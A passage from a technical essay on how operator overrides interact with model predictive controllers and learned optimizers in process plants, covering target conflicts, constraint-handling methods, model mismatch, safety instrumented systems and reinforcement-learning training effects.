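Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their optimizers running in such conditions. Buenemann advises engineers to build in enough flexibility that an outage of one diesel stripper does not disengage the model for the whole diesel pool. That is sensible for production, but it makes operation with missing variables more common. A careful design would replace a missing limit with a cruder one, such as keeping the feed at or below its value when the transmitter last worked. Engineers could also go through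 the HAZOP and match each hazard to a limit in the MPC or to a separate safeguard.

### A model used far from its test data

Most commercial MPCs predict with a linear model fitted to data from plant tests. An override can move the plant away from the test conditions, especially when the optimizer's targets still suit the old limit.

Feedback corrects some of the error. Suppose the impurity is above its limit by e, and the MPC cuts the feed to remove the excess. The model assumes that each extra tonne of feed raises the impurity by G, but the true figure is g. If the MPC tries to remove the whole excess in each correction and the plant settles in between, the remaining excess is:

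```
e(new) = e(old) × (1 − g/G)
```

If g is a third of G, an excess of 0.4 percentage points falls to 0.27 after one correction and 0.18 after two, so the MPC converges slowly to the limit. If g is 2.5 times G, the first correction takes the impurity to 0.6 points below the limit. The optimizer's high feed target then pulls the feed back up, and the impurity ends up 0.9 points above it. Penalties on large moves make real controllers more tolerant of a mismatch between g and G, but they don't help if the two have opposite signs, because every correction then makes the excess larger.

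Flooding can reverse a sign in this way. Extra steam makes the products purer below the flood point and less pure above it. Suppose the operator fixes the feed at 60 and the optimizer sends tighter purity targets, which the MPC can meet only with more steam and reflux. If the trays have fouled since the plant tests, the column may flood before the pressure drop reaches its limit. The MPC then responds to the falling purity by adding steam. According to PTQ (2025), the debutaniser at the Big West refinery ran near or beyond its flood point almost constantly, and operators could not predict when it would flood.

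The air separation study provides some evidence on the other side. Its MPC was linear, yet it held the temperature difference on a nonlinear simulated plant while production rose in the cheaper hours and power use fell at peak prices. But Bloor and colleagues acknowledge that the linear approximation can limit performance, particularly during large transitions. A sudden override is likely to cause such a transition if the old targets are still in force.

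The usual sales argument for learned optimizers makes this premise harder to defend. Tan, who works for Imubit, argues that linear models miss the fouling of cracking furnaces, and that the yields of some reactors change over time even under constant conditions. If he is right, learned optimizers could help most on the units where the MPC's model is worst. But Tan has an interest in stressing the older technology's weaknesses, and an MPC may predict temperatures and pressures well enough to hold their limits even when it predicts product yields badly.

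### Why an MPC does not count as a safety system

All five premises describe a working controller. They don't cover a failed processor, a stuck transmitter or a software fault, the events that process-safety engineers plan for. The main standard these engineers use is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition, *Functional Safety* (2003), distinguishes the basic process control system from safety instrumented systems. The basic system takes signals from the process, operators and other computers, and makes the plant run as desired. Regulators, MPCs and learned optimizers all fit that description.

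A safety instrumented system has a narrower job and does not optimize anything. HSE's *Functional safety* describes sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. A trip shuts something down when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. HSE advises that a trip should not normally reset itself, and that the final valve should move to its safe position when it loses power or signal. An interlock blocks a dangerous action, whether the command comes from an operator or the control system.

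Under the standard, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the standard's own requirements. As a protection layer, they may credit it with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10, whereas safety functions at the four integrity levels reduce risk by a factor of between 10 and 100,000. HSE advises engineers to treat a control system's failure as part of how an accident starts, and not to count the system as protection against it.

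Ed Marszal, a longtime member of the American committee that works on the standard, explains the later edition's rules in a 2025 podcast from Kenexis, the safety consultancy he runs. His example is a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow stops, a tube can overheat and burst. The ordinary control system can cut the flame to a minimum, which avoids a costly restart. A separate safety system shuts off the fuel.

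The later edition allows a risk reduction of at most 10 for the minimum-flame action. Suppose the flow fails once in 10 years, and each failure would burst a tube if nothing intervened. With full credit for the minimum flame, a tube would burst once in 100 years. Adding an independent trip with a risk reduction of 200 would reduce that to once in 20,000 years.

Independence matters in the two-layer design because the optimizer and the MPC can use the same wrong measurement. If the column's pressure-drop transmitter reads too low, the optimizer can raise its feed target and the MPC will accept the higher feed. A trip with its own transmitter would still act. Marszal adds that a backup controller on hot standby does not count as independent, because it shares parts and software with the primary. The standard allows the ordinary control system at most two roles in each accident scenario, including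 starting it. If a control system fault starts the scenario, engineers can claim only one protective action from that system. By the same reasoning, if a bad target starts the accident, an MPC limit could be that one action, provided it didn't rely on the failed equipment.

A defender of the argument can accept all this, because it was never meant to replace trips. Trips can't replace the argument either, because they don't enforce an operator's override. Suppose a heater's trip is set at 400 degrees Celsius, and the operator lowers the normal limit from 380 to 365 to spare a worn tube. If the temperature drifts back to 380, it breaks the operator's limit, but nothing shuts down because the trip's threshold is still 400.

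A learned optimizer may still affect how often trips occur. An MPC can prevent some trips by correcting disturbances early, but an optimizer increases profit by running closer to limits. Buenemann's article describes a small refinery where operators reduced their margin on the flash point of diesel from 5 to 3 degrees Fahrenheit, which raised diesel recovery by 0.4%. A similar change to a temperature or pressure margin would leave less time to respond before a trip. HSE wants control-system failures to trigger protective systems no more often than their designers assumed, so engineers should recheck that assumption when they add a learned layer.

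HSE also advises engineers to treat a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and to assess its risks. It wrote the guidance long before current neural networks, when parts of the underlying international standard were still drafts. The advice clearly covers Imubit's kiln, but it may not cover a network that only sends targets to an MPC.

### Three meanings of "safe"

"The override is safe" can mean that the operator's limit holds, that no other limit is broken, or that the operator can predict what the plant will do. The table lists the premises needed to establish the first two.

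| Premise | Operator's MV limit holds | Operator's CV limit holds | No other limit is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands pass through the MPC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits are in the MPC and binding | That limit | That limit | Every limit |
| The MPC always has a solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every safety variable has a limit | No | No | Yes |
| The model is accurate | No | Yes | Yes |

An MV limit is the easiest to keep because the MPC sets the variable itself. The steam setpoint stays at or below 10 even if the model of the column is badly wrong, as long as the regulator beneath it works. A cap in the control system can replace the first three premises, because it holds the setpoint down whatever the MPC does. Keeping a CV limit also depends on the model and on having enough margin for disturbances the model leaves out.

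An operator's override can be unsafe even when the controller enforces it, because the steam limit can hold while a purity limit is violated. This is the likely outcome when the operator restricts a manipulated variable (MV), the optimizer's old targets remain, and the purity limits are soft.

If all five premises are true, the plant will stay within its limits, but the operator may be unable to predict where within them it will run. With 10 tonnes of steam, the column might process 50 tonnes of feed with the impurity at its limit, or 45 tonnes with purer products. Both are allowed, and which one occurs depends on the optimizer's targets and the MPC's weights. An operator who expected the first result and got the second might conclude that the controller had overreacted to the steam cut.

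According to Imubit's *ai first optimization and control*, operators can take over at any time. That helps if the operator notices the problem and responds correctly. HSE's typical figure is that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. Its best case is one in a hundred, after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training.

Training can make surprises less common. PTQ reports that Big West trained its operators to set constraints and interpret the learned controller's moves. The refinery began with a fairly simple debutaniser application whose moves the staff understood intuitively. Operators and engineers can also use an offline copy of the controller to see how it responds to new constraints. Where an MPC sits below the learned controller, the offline copy would have to include the MPC with its current limits and weights, because the network alone would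 show the operator only the new targets.

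## How targets and limits conflict after an override

After an override, the optimizer's old targets can conflict with the new limits. Targets and limits conflict when no steady state meets all of them at once. The MPC must then miss one target, miss several by a little each, or violate a soft limit. Its weights or priorities determine which.

### Feed and heat

Take a simpler column with two MVs, feed (a) and heat (b). Both use up column capacity, and the optimizer solves:

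```
maximize    4a + 2b                 profit
subject to  a + 2b ≤ 10             column capacity
            0 ≤ a ≤ 6,   b ≥ 0
```

A unit of capacity earns 4 when used for feed and 1 when used for heat. The optimizer therefore sets feed to its maximum of 6 and gives the remaining capacity to heat, which sets the targets to (6, 2) for a profit of 28.

The operator now cuts the capacity to 8, but the requested targets still need 10. If the MPC's target calculation picks the closest allowed point, it minimizes (a − 6)² + (b − 2)² within the new limit. Cutting a unit of heat frees twice as much capacity as cutting a unit of feed, so the closest allowed point lowers heat by twice as much as feed. The MPC then settles at (5.6, 1.2), where the profit is 24.8.

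The most profitable allowed point is (6, 1), with a profit of 26. The override reduced profit by 3.2 in total. Of this, 2.0 is due to the limit and would be lost under any controller that respected it. The other 1.2 was lost because the optimizer maximized profit while the MPC minimized distance to the target. If the optimizer had solved its problem again with the new limit, it would have set the target to (6, 1) and avoided the 1.2 loss.

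The size of the target gap is a poor guide to that second part. The best point is 1 unit from the request and the point the MPC chose is 0.89 units away, so the smaller gap goes with the larger loss. An operator looking at the console would see the capacity at its new limit and both variables near their targets, which looks like good control. *Steady-state Optimality Analysis of MPC Control*, which studies a refinery's catalytic cracker under a commercial MPC, notes that engineers can't always detect suboptimal operation in large units by looking through the controller's parameters. It proposes a systematic check for losses that follow a change of limits.

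Some overrides cannot cause a conflict between the layers. Suppose the capacity stays at 10 and the operator fixes the heat at 3. The feed can then be at most 4, which is both the closest value to the request and the most profitable one. Profit falls from 28 to 22, entirely because of the override. The layers can conflict only when the limits leave the MPC a choice of which variable to move away from its target.

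Relaxing a limit creates no conflict, but the old targets may no longer be the most profitable. If the operator raises the capacity to 12, the MPC can still meet the request of (6, 2) exactly, so the console shows no target gap. However, the column could run at (6, 3) and earn 30, which is 2 more than it earns at (6, 2).

### Weights, units and prices

The closest point changes if the MPC weights the two targets differently. If r is the weight on feed divided by the weight on heat, the plant settles at:

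```
feed = 6 − 2/(1 + 4r)
heat = 2 − 4r/(1 + 4r)
```

As r grows, this approaches the most profitable point, (6, 1), but never reaches it. A penalty proportional to the distance, w_a·|a − 6| + w_b·|b − 2|, can reach it exactly. With equal weights, the whole reduction falls on heat, because taking a unit of capacity from heat adds half as much to the penalty as taking one from feed.

| Tracking rule | Feed | Heat | Profit |
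|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, equal weights | 5.60 | 1.20 | 24.8 |
| Squared distance, feed weighted 10 times more | 5.95 | 1.02 | 25.9 |
| Squared distance, heat weighted 10 times more | 4.57 | 1.71 | 21.7 |
| Proportional distance, equal weights | 6.00 | 1.00 | 26.0 |
| Proportional distance, heat weighted 3 times more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 20.0 |

The capacity limit holds in every row, but in the worst row the disagreement between the layers causes a loss of 6, three times the loss from the limit itself. Under the two proportional rules, the plant also jumps directly from (6, 1) to (4, 2) once heat has more than twice the weight of feed.

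The choice of units also affects where the plant settles. If engineers measure heat in units a third as large, the request becomes 6 instead of 2, and every deviation in heat counts nine times as much in the squared distance. With nominally equal weights, the plant then settles at a feed of 4.62, and profit falls to 21.8. The result also depends on which variables the calculation compares. In *Real-time Economic Optimization for an Integrated Plant via a Dynamic Optimization Scheme*, Tosukhowong and Lee put a least-squares step between a plant-wide optimizer and the MPCs of individual process units. The step finds the allowed MV values closest to the requested ones, but they note that it could find the closest CV values instead, depending on the plant's objective. The two versions generally produce different results for the same request.

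Giving feed a very large weight solves the problem only while feed is the more valuable variable. Suppose prices change so that profit is a + 4b, and heat can be at most 4. With a capacity of 10, the optimizer now sets targets of (2, 4), for a profit of 18. After the cut to 8, the best point is (0, 4), which earns 16. An MPC that keeps feed at its target goes to (2, 3) and earns 14, slightly less than the 14.4 it would have earned with equal weights.

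A learned optimizer changes its targets as prices change, so which targets the MPC should sacrifice to stay within its limits also changes. If the MPC's weights are fixed, they may reflect priorities that no longer match the optimizer's current targets.

### Ranking and spreading

Engineers have two main ways to decide how the MPC violates its requirements when it cannot satisfy all of them. With ranking, they order the variables by importance, and the controller gives up the requirements on the lowest-ranked ones first. With spreading, the controller violates every requirement a little, and the more important ones less.

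One advantage of ranking is that an engineer can state it in words. *Formulating Steady-State Targets Using Prioritized Objective Functions* (Zheng, Keenan and colleagues, 2016), a patent application from the vendor AspenTech, describes how a target calculation usually works. The calculation first finds the smallest possible violations of the CV limits while keeping every MV within its limits. It then minimizes a single weighted sum of costs over the MVs. Engineers adjust the cost factors by trial and error until the plant behaves as the operating goals require, and they may have to start again if the model or the operating conditions change.

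Their alternative replaces the single sum with a sequence. The user chooses a direction and a rank for each important MV, such as maximizing the feed through a heater first and its outlet temperature second. The calculation takes the MVs in that order and never undoes an earlier result. On the feed-and-heat column, maximizing feed first and heat second gives (6, 1) after the override, with no weights to tune. However, it would give the same point after the price change, earning only 10 where 16 was possible.

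#### The depropanizer simulation

In *A Better Way to Handle Constraints*, Cutler, Golden and Johnston argue for spreading, which they call smearing. They compared it with ranking on a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. Cutler founded the company that commercialized Dynamic Matrix Control, an early MPC product. At the time of the article he ran Cutler Technology, which had developed the controller the article recommends.

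An optimizer set targets for the feed rate, the temperatures at the top and bottom of the column, and the pressure at the top, which together used all four of the MPC's degrees of freedom. With an upper limit of 3.62 psi on the pressure drop across the column, the controller met all four targets exactly. The researchers then lowered that limit by about 2%, to 3.55 psi, and left the targets unchanged, as would happen if an operator tightened a limit and the optimizer didn't respond.

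No steady state could now satisfy everything. In the first test, the controller spread the violation using importance values that the engineers had set. At its limit, 0.01 psi of pressure drop counted as much as:

- 3.0 thousand barrels a day of feed
- 0.70 degrees Fahrenheit at the top of the column
- 2.0 degrees at the bottom
- 0.2 psi of top pressure

The controller moved each target by about 9.6% of its importance value. For instance, the feed moved by 0.289 thousand barrels a day, which is 9.6% of its importance value of 3.0. A controller produces equal shares like these if it divides each violation by its importance and minimizes the largest result. The pressure drop came down smoothly to its new limit.

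To imitate ranking, Cutler and colleagues switched off the lowest-ranked constraint, the feed requirement. The feed setpoint then reached its own lower limit of 21.2 thousand barrels a day before the pressure drop was low enough, so they also switched off the next constraint up, the bottom temperature. The calculation then found a solution, but it wasn't close to the original operating point.

| Change from the optimizer's target | Spreading | Dropping feed and bottom temperature |
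|---|---|---|
| Feed, thousand barrels a day | −0.289 | +2.5 |
| Bottom temperature, °F | −0.193 | −4.06 |
| Top temperature, °F | +0.068 | 0 |
| Top pressure, psi | +0.019 | 0 |

Under ranking, tightening the limit on pressure drop drove the feed to its upper limit, the opposite of what most operators would expect. The bottom temperature moved about 21 times as far as under spreading. The two highest-ranked targets stayed exactly where the optimizer had set them.

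The comparison favours spreading partly because the tests gave the controller different objectives. In the spreading test, the controller had no economic objective of its own and only minimized movement, while in the ranking tests it used its ordinary costs. Once the constraints on feed and bottom temperature were dropped, the controller could move those variables away from the optimizer's values to reduce its costs. The costs therefore probably contributed as much as the ranking to the rise in feed. A third test that dropped the same constraints but still minimized movement would have separated the two effects.

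Dropping a constraint completely is the crudest way to rank constraints. *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues) describes a method that relaxes limits in a priority order chosen by the user and computes the best relaxation for that order. It requires solving one extra linear program (an optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints). On the depropanizer, this method would presumably have lowered the feed to 21.2 and then reduced the bottom temperature only as far as the pressure drop required. The feed would still have fallen much further than it did under spreading, but the bottom temperature would probably not have dropped four degrees.

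#### What each method does to the operator's limit

Cutler and colleagues give good reasons not to drop constraints. Limits on controlled variables reflect product specifications, equipment and safety, and a linear program ignores a dropped variable altogether. An operator who lowers a pressure-drop limit to prevent flooding could therefore cause the controller to stop enforcing a temperature limit.

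Spreading the violation also has a weakness, because the operator's new limit becomes one of the requirements that share it. In the feed-and-heat example, suppose the controller gives equal importance to a unit of feed, a unit of heat and a unit of capacity. It then misses each requirement by 0.5, and the column runs at a capacity of 8.5 although the operator entered 8. If capacity matters a hundred times more than the other two, the column runs at 8.007. On the depropanizer, an equal share for the pressure drop would have left it about 0.001 psi above the limit, too little to notice. The operator probably can't see the relative importance assigned to the limit, which determines how closely the controller keeps to it.

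An engineer could combine the two methods by ranking the operator's limit above all the targets and spreading the shortfall among the targets. The limit then holds whenever some steady state satisfies it, and no single target has to absorb the whole shortfall. If two operators' limits conflict, the engineer still has to decide which one takes priority.

Spreading the miss across both targets also fails to reach the profitable point. When feed and heat are equally important and the capacity limit is hard, each target is missed by two thirds of a unit, and the column earns 24.0, less than at the closest point. Cutler and colleagues want the MPC to follow the optimizer's targets and have no economic objective of its own, so that the two layers cannot conflict. That removes one source of disagreement while the targets are current. After an override the targets are out of date, and an MPC with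 no economic information cannot determine which of them was worth keeping.

### When the layers use different models

So far, the optimizer and the MPC have used the same model of the column. In a real plant, they normally use different models, so their targets and limits can conflict even before an operator intervenes.

Cutler, Golden and Johnston (2014), in *RTO has not Realized its Potential Due to Conflict with MPC*, call the interface between RTO and MPC the main technical reason for RTO's disappointing record, although they also blame management and politics. The traditional optimizer uses nonlinear equations from physics and chemistry and corrects them only after the plant reaches steady state, which can take hours. The MPC corrects its linear model every minute. The two models also have different independent variables, which makes it hard to compare their predictions for a given change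 in feed or steam.

A learned optimizer removes some of these differences. It can send new targets every few minutes, and a neural model that takes the MPC's own MVs as inputs would be much easier to compare with the MPC's model. But the neural model will still differ from a linear one wherever the plant is nonlinear, and capturing that nonlinearity is often the reason for buying the neural model.

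#### Where the mismatch collects

For example, three heaters might warm one stream to a fixed temperature. The optimizer calculates that this takes 30 units of heat and requests 10 from each heater. The stream actually needs 33, which the MPC detects through temperature feedback.

If the MPC has no targets for the three heaters and treats them alike, each supplies 11. If it must hold the first heater at 10, the other two supply 11.5 each. If it must hold two of them at 10, the third supplies 13 and makes up the entire error of 3. If that heater can only reach 12, the MPC cannot hold the temperature. An operator who fixes a heater by hand has the same effect as a target that the MPC must meet, because either one leaves one fewer heater to make up the error.

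MathWorks' *Setting Targets for Manipulated Variables* gives the corresponding rule for its software. If a plant has more MVs than outputs, engineers can set targets for as many MVs as there are extras, and the remaining MVs take whatever values the outputs require.

The problem is common in industrial controllers because many of them calculate their steady state with a linear program and treat an external target as a limit whose upper and lower values are equal. Cutler and colleagues describe a controller in which such targets take up 60% of the degrees of freedom. The linear program must then use the remaining 40% both to optimize its own economics and to absorb the whole mismatch, and it often has no solution. They report that engineers usually respond by cutting the number of targets to between 20% and 40% of the degrees of freedom. This leaves more freedom to absorb the mismatch, but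 the MPC's own costs then determine most of the plant's steady state, which may lead to a different operating point from the optimizer's.

A partial override uses up degrees of freedom in the same way. A plant with ten MVs and four targets has six degrees of freedom left. If the operator fixes two MVs that have no targets and a tighter limit becomes active on a CV, only three remain while the optimizer keeps sending four targets. A setup that worked despite the mismatch in normal operation can then fail.

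#### Which variables receive targets

The US patent *Interface between processing environment optimization layers* (2021) shows that the choice of variables can matter as much as the number of targets, and describes the usual selection as ad hoc.

Its example is a distillation column with four MVs: feed flow, reflux, column pressure and bottom temperature. At the optimizer's best operating point, only two limits are active, those on column pressure and bottom-product impurity. A linear program's solution always has as many active constraints as MVs, so on its own the MPC's linear program would push the column to two more limits that the optimizer's solution avoids. Two external targets prevent this, but someone has to choose them.

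The patent's method chooses the targets by condition number, which measures how much a set of equations can amplify small errors. For the first target, the current drawn by a pump gives a condition number of 233, the steam valve position gives 3,652 and the impurity of the top product gives 11,863, so the method selects the pump current. For the second target, every remaining controlled variable gives a condition number above the patent's threshold of 1,000, so the method instead fixes a manipulated variable, the feed flow, which gives 249.

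With targets on the pump current and the feed, the column's published gains imply that a correction of 0.01 to the predicted bottom impurity makes the linear program move the reflux by about 2.4 units. With the top impurity in place of the pump current, the same correction moves the reflux by about 42 units, out of an allowed range of 60. The two impurities respond to reflux and temperature in almost the same proportions, so the program has to make very large moves to change one without the other. The MPC uses feedback to revise its predictions every minute, and with the wrong targets the reflux could swing back and forth with each revision.

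The calculation assumes that a particular set of limits is active, and an override changes that set. If an operator fixes the reflux on this column, only the bottom temperature can be adjusted to meet both the impurity limit and the pump-current target. One reason the patent gives for preferring targets on CVs is that many MPC products treat CV constraints as soft, so the target can be relaxed when the linear program has no solution. Here the impurity limit might be relaxed as well, depending on the weights.

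#### Feedback corrects the level but not the slope

*Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target*, by Shead, Muske and Rossiter, showed that when the plant can't reach the requested target, mismatch between the plant and the MPC's model often keeps the controller from converging to the correct target. This can happen even though the MPC's feedback removes the steady error between the model and the plant. If the plant can reach the request, mismatch at most slows the controller down.

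Suppose the MPC for the feed-and-heat column assumes that a unit of heat uses 1.5 units of capacity when it really uses 2. Capacity use still settles at exactly 8, because feedback shifts the prediction until it matches the measurement. But the model underestimates how much capacity cutting heat frees, so the MPC settles at (5.5, 1.25) instead of (5.6, 1.2), and profit is 24.5 instead of 24.8. If the model assumed 3 units, the MPC would cut heat further and profit would happen to rise to 25.1. In each case the limit holds, and the MPC settles at the closest allowed point according to its model.

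Larger errors can have much larger effects. Shead and colleagues used a plant with two inputs, each between −3 and 3, and these long-run responses:

```
plant:   y₁ =  6u₁ − 4u₂           model:   y₁ = 12.5u₁ − 7.5u₂
         y₂ = −4u₁ + 6u₂                    y₂ =  2.5u₁ + 2.5u₂
```

The requested outputs are (−10, 50), which the plant cannot reach. The MPC correctly sets the second input to its maximum of 3, but its model has the wrong sign for the first input's effect on y₂, so it adjusts that input in the wrong direction. With these gains, it settles at u₁ = 1.6, where the outputs are about (−2.3, 11.5), 39 units from the request. The closest reachable point is at u₁ = −2.2, where the outputs are about (−25.4, 26.9), 28 units from the request. The controller is stable, its predictions match its measurements, and no other point is better according to its model.

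The researchers say they chose badly wrong gains for this example to make the problem visible, but they found the same kind of offset with much smaller errors. Their analysis also shows when a plant avoids the offset. With one MV and one CV, the model's gain only needs the right sign. With several variables and one active limit, the model must have the direction of that limit in output space almost exactly right. With two or more active limits, the plant operates at a corner, and a fairly inaccurate model may still lead to the correct one.

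An override often produces the difficult case, because tightening one limit makes the requested target unreachable and leaves the plant sliding along that limit. Shead and colleagues describe single active limits as common.

A later paper by Shead, Muske and Rossiter, *Adaptive steady-state target optimization using iterative modified gradient-based methods*, fixed the same example. Its method estimates the plant's true slopes from recent steady states and uses them to correct the target calculation, which brought the plant to the true closest point. However, the plant has to settle before each correction, and the software sometimes has to move it slightly to estimate a slope. The setpoints also failed to converge unless the correction was damped to half its size or less. If a column's targets changed before it settled, the method would have no steady states from which to estimate the slopes.

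#### Tracking the limits instead of the point

Studies of other plants have found similar problems. Vaccari and Pannocchia (2018), in *A Modifier-Adaptation Strategy towards Offset-Free Economic MPC*, describe a stirred-tank reactor in which neither a tracking MPC nor one that optimizes cost directly reached the best steady state, because the model did not match the plant. They also propose modifying the target problem. Nikandrov (2007) studied linear programs that set targets for an MPC and showed that under certain conditions the setpoints may never settle, even without disturbances.

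Mismatch can also arise when targets come from a steady-state calculation but the plant is still changing. Tosukhowong and Lee simulated a reactor, a storage tank and a separator joined by a large recycle stream, and asked for 20% more production. An optimizer that used only steady-state responses and ran every 10 hours made abrupt changes, and the product's concentration briefly fell below its lower limit. An hourly optimizer with a simplified dynamic model made gentler changes. The MPCs had soft CV limits, which permitted the violation.

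The most useful comparison of target calculations for an override is in *Steady-state target optimization designs for integrating real-time optimization and model predictive control* (Marchetti, Ferramosca and González, 2013), which tests three of them in simulations with model mismatch. The standard one finds the steady state closest to the optimizer's setpoints. The second tracks the limits that were active in the optimizer's solution, and uses the requested input values only for the remaining degrees of freedom. The third solves an approximation of the optimizer's own problem instead of minimizing distance. The main advantage of the second and third was that the plant settled at more profitable points.

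The feed-and-heat column shows why the second design could help after an override. The optimizer's request of (6, 2) had two active limits, the maximum feed and the capacity. A calculation that tracks those limits keeps the feed at 6 and uses all of the new capacity of 8, which gives (6, 1). After the price change, the active limits are the maximum heat and the capacity, and the same rule gives (0, 4). Both are the best points for their prices, and neither requires retuning a weight.

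The rule works only if the same limits stay active after the cut. If the operator reduces the capacity to 5, the column cannot hold the feed at 6 even with no heat, so the two tracked limits conflict. The best point is then (5, 0), and the MPC's weights or priorities again determine how close the column gets to it.

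## What the learned optimizer learns from a target that is not met

Tracking the active limits can bring the plant close to its best point after an override, but the optimizer above the MPC keeps sending its old targets unless its inputs change. The air separation agent, for example, doesn't observe the MPC's limits, so it could not distinguish a compressor capped by an operator from a worn one. A higher production target may help a plant that is merely slow to catch up, but it achieves nothing if the plant is already at an operator's cap. In that case, the agent should plan for a smaller stock when prices peak.

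The reward that Bloor and colleagues designed does not distinguish the two cases either. A missed production target lowers the agent's reward only if it raises the electricity bill or leads to a penalty for breaking a limit. The agent also doesn't observe its own previous target, so it cannot work out how far the plant fell short.

### Many requests, one outcome

In the feed-and-heat example, an operator cuts the capacity from 10 to 8, and the MPC moves to the allowed point closest to the request. The table shows where the plant settles for five requests, written as (feed, heat), during the cut and after the operator lifts it.

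| Request | Plant at capacity 8 | Profit | Plant at capacity 10 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | (6, 1) | 26 | (6, 1) | 26 |
| (6, 2) | (5.6, 1.2) | 24.8 | (6, 2) | 28 |
| (6.4, 1.8) | (6, 1) | 26 | (6, 1.8) | 27.6 |
| (7, 3) | (6, 1) | 26 | (6, 2) | 28 |
| (8, 5) | (6, 1) | 26 | (6, 2) | 28 |

During the cut, four of the five requests put the plant at (6, 1) and give a reward of 26, so the reward does not distinguish them. The request (8, 5) has one more unit of feed and two more of heat than (7, 3), and the target calculation removes feed and heat in that same ratio when it brings a request back to the capacity limit.

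Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They studied safety filters, which correct an action by the same calculation that finds the closest allowed target with equal weights. They prove that, if the set of safe actions is convex, all unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same boundary point lead to the same next state and reward.

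This matters because many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. If many requests have the same true value, an accurate critic's estimate is flat across them and provides no direction for adjusting the policy. At a request of (8, 3), any small change still leaves the plant at (6, 1), so the estimate is flat in every direction. At a request of (6, 2), it is flat only directly towards or away from the capacity limit.

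Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated four-rotor drone. Without a filter, the policy converged to the best action, which happened to be safe. With the filter, the policy's actions stayed outside the safe set, and even the filtered actions fell short of the best one. But a trained critic always has some error, which can supply some of the missing slope. In their full experiments on four tasks, ordinary training with the filter had no convergence problems.

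The derivative of the filtered action with respect to the requested one is zero in the direction that the filter removes, so passing it to the policy during training still provides no information in that direction. Several training runs that used this derivative failed to converge on the harder tasks. Extra terms in the training objective fixed this, but training took 3 to 12 times as long as with the filter left in the environment.

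### When the operator lifts the limit

The requests that looked identical during the cut produce different results afterwards. With the capacity back at 10, a request of (6, 1) leaves the plant where it is, with profit 2 below the best, while (7, 3) and (8, 5) move it to the best point, (6, 2). The exaggerated requests are better here because more feed and more heat always raise profit.

An exaggerated target reduces profit when the most profitable operating point is inside the equipment's limits. Suppose the most profitable steam flow is 12 tonnes an hour, the equipment allows 14, and an operator has set a limit of 10. The controller holds the steam at 10 whether the target is 12 or 30. When the operator removes the limit, the steam rises to 12 with the first target and to 14 with the second.

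Simple controllers have a similar problem called integral windup. A PI controller adds up its past errors and uses the sum to set the valve. Suppose a temperature controller raises its steam demand by 0.1 t/h every minute for each degree that the temperature is too low. If the temperature is 5 degrees too low and the steam is already at its limit, the sum grows by 0.5 t/h every minute and reaches 30 t/h after an hour. When the temperature later rises 5 degrees above its setpoint, the sum takes another hour to fall back, and the steam stays at its limit for most of that time.

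A fixed policy without memory has no such sum. For the same observations, it sends the same request after ten hours of an override as after ten minutes, and the MPC can start moving to that request as soon as the limit is gone. But the observations may depend on how long the override has lasted. In the air separation unit, a capped compressor leaves the tank emptier every hour, and the agent may respond by raising its production target further. A policy that sends increments, like the one that raised the feed target to 66 while the plant stayed at 50, accumulates them the way a PI controller accumulates error.

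### Frozen, still learning or refitted

An optimizer can learn from a missed target only if it keeps training while it runs. Engineers often fix the policy after training, as Bloor and colleagues did with the air separation agent. In the feed-and-heat example, a fixed policy keeps setting the target (6, 2) and earns 24.8 for as long as the cut lasts. Its earnings then return to 28 because the override has not changed the policy.

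If training continues during the override, the policy can recover part of the loss. The request of (6, 2) leaves the plant at (5.6, 1.2) on the capacity limit, and profit rises as the plant moves along the limit towards (6, 1). The critic's slope moves the request in the same direction, from (6, 2) to (6.4, 1.8), which brings the plant to (6, 1). This recovers the 1.2 of profit lost to the disagreement between the layers, but the policy now requests a feed above the maximum of 6. If the operator lifts the capacity limit, the plant settles at (6, 1.8) and earns 27.6, so the policy needs more training to get back to 28.

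If engineers had capped feed requests at 6, training would have led to (6, 1). That request matches the plant's actual operating point, but after the override it earns 26, less than the exaggerated request. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed more generally that a learning policy may adapt to altered actions or ignore them, depending on its learning objective and on whether training uses the requested or the executed action.

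Refitting an optimizer's neural model of the plant to recent data can also introduce errors if the data contain the requested steam flow instead of the actual flow. In the distillation column, the feed fell from 60 to 50 tonnes an hour when an operator cut the steam limit from 12 to 10. If the optimizer still requests 12, the data show 12 tonnes of steam with feeds of both 60 and 50. A model fitted to equal amounts of data from before and after the cut predicts a feed of 55, so it underestimates the feed that 12 tonnes of steam can support, even after the lower limit is removed.

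Recording the applied steam flow avoids that error, because 12 tonnes is then paired with 60 and 10 tonnes with 50. The method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both actions during training, adding the executed action to the plant model's data and the requested action to the policy's data.

Even correct records can contain too little information to distinguish between models. During a long override, the steam flow may stay at exactly 10 for weeks. A model in which each tonne of steam supports 5 tonnes of feed then fits the data from those weeks no better than one in which steam makes no difference. Engineers who refit only to recent data could lose a relationship that the older data had established.

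### Targets used as levers

Nobody expects the plant to reach the target of (6.4, 1.8), but requesting it makes the MPC do something profitable. A policy trained above an MPC may discover such requests by itself, because its reward depends on where the plant goes, not on whether the target was realistic.

Legged robots provide the clearest evidence. Many of their policies send target positions for the joints to a simple controller, which applies a torque that grows with the distance between the target and the actual position. According to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), the joint never reaches the target during the motion, and the policy in effect controls torque. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) makes the lever explicit. Its training data come from an MPC that outputs torques, and the researchers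 convert each torque into a target by running the joint controller's formula backwards:

```
target = position + (torque + K_d × velocity) / K_p
```

If the joint is at rest at 0.5 radians, K_p is 20 and the desired torque is 10, the target is 1.0 radian. The target's only purpose is to produce that torque.

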